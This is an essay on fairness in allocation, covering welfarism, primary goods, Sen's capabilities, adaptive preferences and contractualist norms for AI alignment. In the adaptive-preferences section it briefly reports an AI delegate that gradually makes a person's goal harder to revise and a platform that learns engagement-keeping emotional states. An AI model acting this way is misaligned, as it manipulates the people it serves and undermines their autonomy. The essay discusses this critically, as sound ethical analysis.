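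Some philosophers think that utility is the wrong thing to compare, whether or not people share a utility function. In his 1979 lecture, Sen defines "welfarism" as the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on people's utilities. The utilitarian rule and the maximin rule are both welfarist when they compare utilities. Rawls objected that a welfarist must count the pleasure people take in discriminating against others as much as any other pleasure of the same strength. Sen adds that someone who gives this pleasure some value, but less than an equally intense pleasure from food or work, also rejects welfarism.

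### Primary goods

Rawls proposed comparing people by their primary goods, which are things that every rational person presumably wants, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. He held that everyone should have the same basic liberties and that these take priority. He then applied maximin to an index of primary goods, not to utilities.

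A planner who uses this measure can compare people's incomes and rights without estimating anyone's utility. The measure also avoids rewarding expensive tastes. If maximin compared utilities, it would give extra income to someone who needs champagne and caviar to be as satisfied as others are with beer and a sandwich. Rawls thought that people are responsible for their own aims, so having expensive tastes doesn't entitle anyone to more.

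But disabled people don't get more either. If Ada and Ben have equal incomes and rights, they count as equally well off, even though Ada must pay for medicine. Rawls defended setting such cases aside because they can distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that ignoring disabilities for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because needs also vary with climate, working conditions and body size.

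Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes two poor people. One has more income and eats more, but is worse nourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Someone who compared only their incomes or food would rank their standards of living the wrong way round.

Sen concedes that primary goods would be quite a good measure if people were very similar. A planner who compares people by primary goods therefore has to assume that everyone can do roughly the same things with the same goods, but not that everyone has the same utility function.

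The philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to fix the approach by counting health and talent as resources too. People who lack them would get compensation based on how much insurance others would have bought against the same disadvantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), critics object that the method relies on what non-disabled people would pay, so their mistaken beliefs about living with a disability would affect the compensation.

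### A disabled person who is content

In Sen's original example, the disabled person has less utility than the pleasure-wizard, so a planner can justify helping the disabled person by pointing to the shortfall. Sen then removes the shortfall by supposing that they have a cheerful disposition, low aspirations, or a religious faith that makes the disability easier to accept.

Suppose Ada's cheerfulness adds 3.54 to her utility at every income, so that her utility is ½√a + 3.54 and Ben's is √b. With 50 units each, both have a utility of 7.07.

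| Rule | Ada's share of 100 units |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 20 |
| Maximin, comparing utilities | 50 |
| Maximin, comparing incomes | 50 |

Ada gets no more than half under any of these rules. If she needs a wheelchair to leave her house, and we think she has a claim to extra money for one, the claim must rest on something other than her utility or her income. Sen thinks it rests on her being unable to move about.

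A welfarist could reply that a contented Ada doesn't need help. This is easier to accept if utility means happiness and Ada really doesn't mind staying at home. But Dworkin points out that many disabled people have high levels of welfare, and few of us think they therefore have no claim to help. He also suggests that we would hesitate to let the state buy someone an expensive musical instrument instead of mobility equipment, even if the instrument would improve their welfare more. The philosopher Richard Arneson raises the opposite worry, that people may waste or ignore opportunities that do nothing for their wellbeing. A more accurate measure of Ada's happiness wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about what people are owed.

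### Capabilities

Sen calls the things a person manages to do or be "functionings". Examples include being well nourished and, in a case he takes from Adam Smith, being able to appear in public without shame. A person's capabilities are the functionings they can achieve, whether or not they choose to. "Basic capability equality" is equality in the ability to do certain basic things, such as moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs and taking part in the life of the community.

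This measure takes into account Ada's need for medicine and a wheelchair, however cheerful she is. It also suggests remedies besides income. A ramp or an accessible bus can give her the capability to get around even if she can't walk.

But capabilities are harder to add up than incomes. In an example from Matsuyama, two people, Ada and Ben, divide ten units of a good that they use for two functionings, say mobility and social life. Each unit raises the most Ben can achieve by 2 points in each functioning. It raises the most Ada can achieve by 1 point in mobility and 1.5 in social life.

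| Split (Ada, Ben) | Most Ada can achieve (mobility, social life) | Most Ben can achieve (mobility, social life) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5.0, 7.5 | 10.0, 10.0 |
| (5.71, 4.29) | 5.7, 8.6 | 8.6, 8.6 |
| (6.15, 3.85) | 6.2, 9.2 | 7.7, 7.7 |

The split in the second row gives Ada and Ben the largest possible set of options in common, but Ben can still do everything Ada can and more. The split in the last row makes their options as similar as possible. Ben then has more mobility and Ada can have more social life, so who is better off depends on how much each functioning counts. They tie if the two count equally. Ben is ahead if mobility counts twice as much as social life, and Ada is ahead if the reverse is true.

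The choice of weights matters less for what Ada should receive. If the planner equalises the weighted totals, her share is 57% when only social life counts and 67% when only mobility does, so she gets more than half whatever the weights. The range would be wider if her disability affected only one of the two. Matsuyama proves more generally that both ways of equalising capabilities satisfy the weaker version of Sen's Weak Equity Axiom, so they can be just as demanding as the axiom when someone's disadvantage is severe.

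Ada gets more in this example because the planner both measures capabilities and equalises them. Sen notes that a planner could instead add them up, as utilitarians add up utilities. That planner would give Ben everything, because each unit produces 4 points in total for Ben and 2.5 for Ada. Replacing utility with capability still leaves open how to weigh one person's gain against another's.

Somebody must also decide which capabilities belong on the list. Martha Nussbaum chooses those a person needs for a life with dignity, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her list as one that can grow but can't lose a central item. Elizabeth Anderson instead asks what people need to function as equal citizens. Sen accepted that the weight given to each capability would depend on the society. Many theorists avoid some of the weighing by proposing to guarantee everyone a minimum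 of each capability, but a minimum high enough for a decent life may be out of reach for people with some severe impairments.

### Adaptive preferences

Ada might be content because she has a sunny temperament, or because she has stopped hoping for anything better. When people adjust their desires to what they think they can get, philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Sen argues that people society treats badly often lack the courage to desire what others desire with confidence. Robbins thought that science can't compare the strength of different people's desires. Sen disagrees, but he thinks such comparisons are a poor guide to who is better off: "The issue is not impossibility, but distortion."

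This is a serious problem for a system that learns from stated satisfaction. Suppose the school's system asks both pupils how satisfied they are with their tutoring and moves hours to whoever is less satisfied. Ada has had two hours a week for years, expects no more, and answers 8 out of 10. Ben is used to eight hours and also answers 8. The system leaves the hours as they are. If it moved an hour to Ada, Ben would report being less satisfied and the system would move it back. Both pupils may be reporting their feelings accurately and on the same scale, so better measurement wouldn't help.

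Asking for comparisons instead of ratings helps only partly. Ada would probably still choose three hours over two. But if she has learned to care less about the difference, she may choose less consistently than Ben, which would reduce her influence on a reward model.

An AI system can also cause people's preferences to adapt. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a platform that learns which emotional states keep people engaged, and an AI delegate that pursues a person's stated goal while gradually making that goal harder for them to revise. If people are satisfied with a system that has changed what they want, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it has served them well.

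Discounting what disabled people say would be the wrong response. Jessica Begon writes in *Disability, rationality, and justice* that taking adapted preferences at face value can hide injustice, but dismissing people's judgements of their own lives is also unjust, especially when others already distrust them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds no reason to think that disabled people form preferences less rationally than others do. It gives the example of health planners who ask people how many years with a disability they would trade for each year without it, and then count disabled people's years for less.

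A developer who doubled Ada's reported need would also be replacing her judgement with a guess. It would be better to tell her how many hours other pupils get before asking what she wants, and to check what she can do with the hours she has. Neither step removes the problem, but both give her a chance to correct the developer.

### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with norms that the people it affects would negotiate for its role, rather than with people's combined preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user within limits that protect everyone else. The proposal is a form of contractualism, the view that principles get their authority from fair agreement among the people they apply to.

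Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already relies partly on agreed norms. Developers often ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. The replies are evidence of whether the answer meets a standard, so adding them up doesn't measure total welfare. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, giving every judgement equal weight will produce a harmful system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the annotators whom the harm would affect most. Copyright holders might also have a veto over a system that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

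Separate assistants for Ada and Ben could follow the same norms while giving her short answers and him long ones. Neither pupil has to lose out, so nobody has to weigh her gain against his. Separate assistants have this advantage over a single reward model when one person's answer has little effect on anyone else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons for their proposal. No developer has much incentive to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially, but self-interested developers might accept norms that benefit them all. Following a limited set of norms also takes less information than inferring everyone's preferences. On moral grounds, they argue that people will probably never agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes. Where people can't agree on norms either, a system could follow those they would hypothetically accept, or each group could run its own system. Zhi-Xuan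 and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is more dangerous when one group's system seriously harms others.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to institutions, with AI agents that recognise social norms and look for contracts that each side could justify to the other.

### The case for aggregating anyway

Even with separate assistants, the school still has only ten hours of tutoring to divide, and a norm such as "give hours according to need" leaves open whether Ada's slower learning is a greater need than Ben's coming exam. A defender of aggregation can therefore reply that people choosing norms still have to decide whose burdens count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that one person's severe illness should outweigh another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. The copyright veto likewise puts the holders' claims above the readers' enjoyment. *Resource Rational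 Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), a related proposal, describes the aim of contractualism as "mutual benefit", which it defines in terms of preferences or welfare.

The defender can also use Harsanyi's theorem to warn that a rule that doesn't maximise a weighted sum can choose one option when everyone prefers another. Suppose a medical assistant could answer questions about drug doses. In every 1,000 users, 999 gain 1 unit from the answer, but one misreads it and loses 100. Nobody knows in advance who that will be, so each user expects to gain about 0.9 units and prefers an assistant that answers. A norm against seriously harming anyone to give others small benefits would make the assistant refuse.

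The point about burdens is hard to answer, although a norm could compare people's capabilities or needs instead of their utilities. The warning about unanimity is weaker, because users who all prefer a different norm can renegotiate. If they keep the old one, it may be because they think the user who gets hurt would have a fair complaint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that an AI must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, on which the theorem depends.

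People who want to aggregate preferences must also agree on the weights, which the theorem does not specify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect this to be harder than agreeing on norms. That is plausible for traffic rules, which avoid most comparisons between people, but much less so for the tutoring hours, where choosing a norm largely means choosing the weights.

Any agreement also depends on the procedure that produced it. Suppose Ada and Ben bargain over 100 units, and if they fail to agree, Ben keeps 60 and Ada gets nothing. If they split the remaining 40 equally, Ada ends up with 20 and Ben with 80, the same shares as under the utilitarian rule. If they had both started from nothing, they would have got 50 each. Both procedures split the gains from agreement equally, but the first preserves Ben's initial advantage.

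Majority voting tends to suppress minority voices. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) considers adjusting a group's norms towards its individual members, but cautions that this alone may not correct imbalances of power.

Disabled people have particular reason to worry about who takes part in agreeing on norms. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, but he let them assume that nobody they represented had a severe and permanent disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that they would then have no self-interested reason to spend resources on including such people. Lawrence Becker is more hopeful, because even selfish bargainers know that they or their relatives may become disabled. Others propose appointing representatives for people who can't negotiate for themselves. Those representatives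 would have to judge how each norm affected somebody whose life might be very different from their own.
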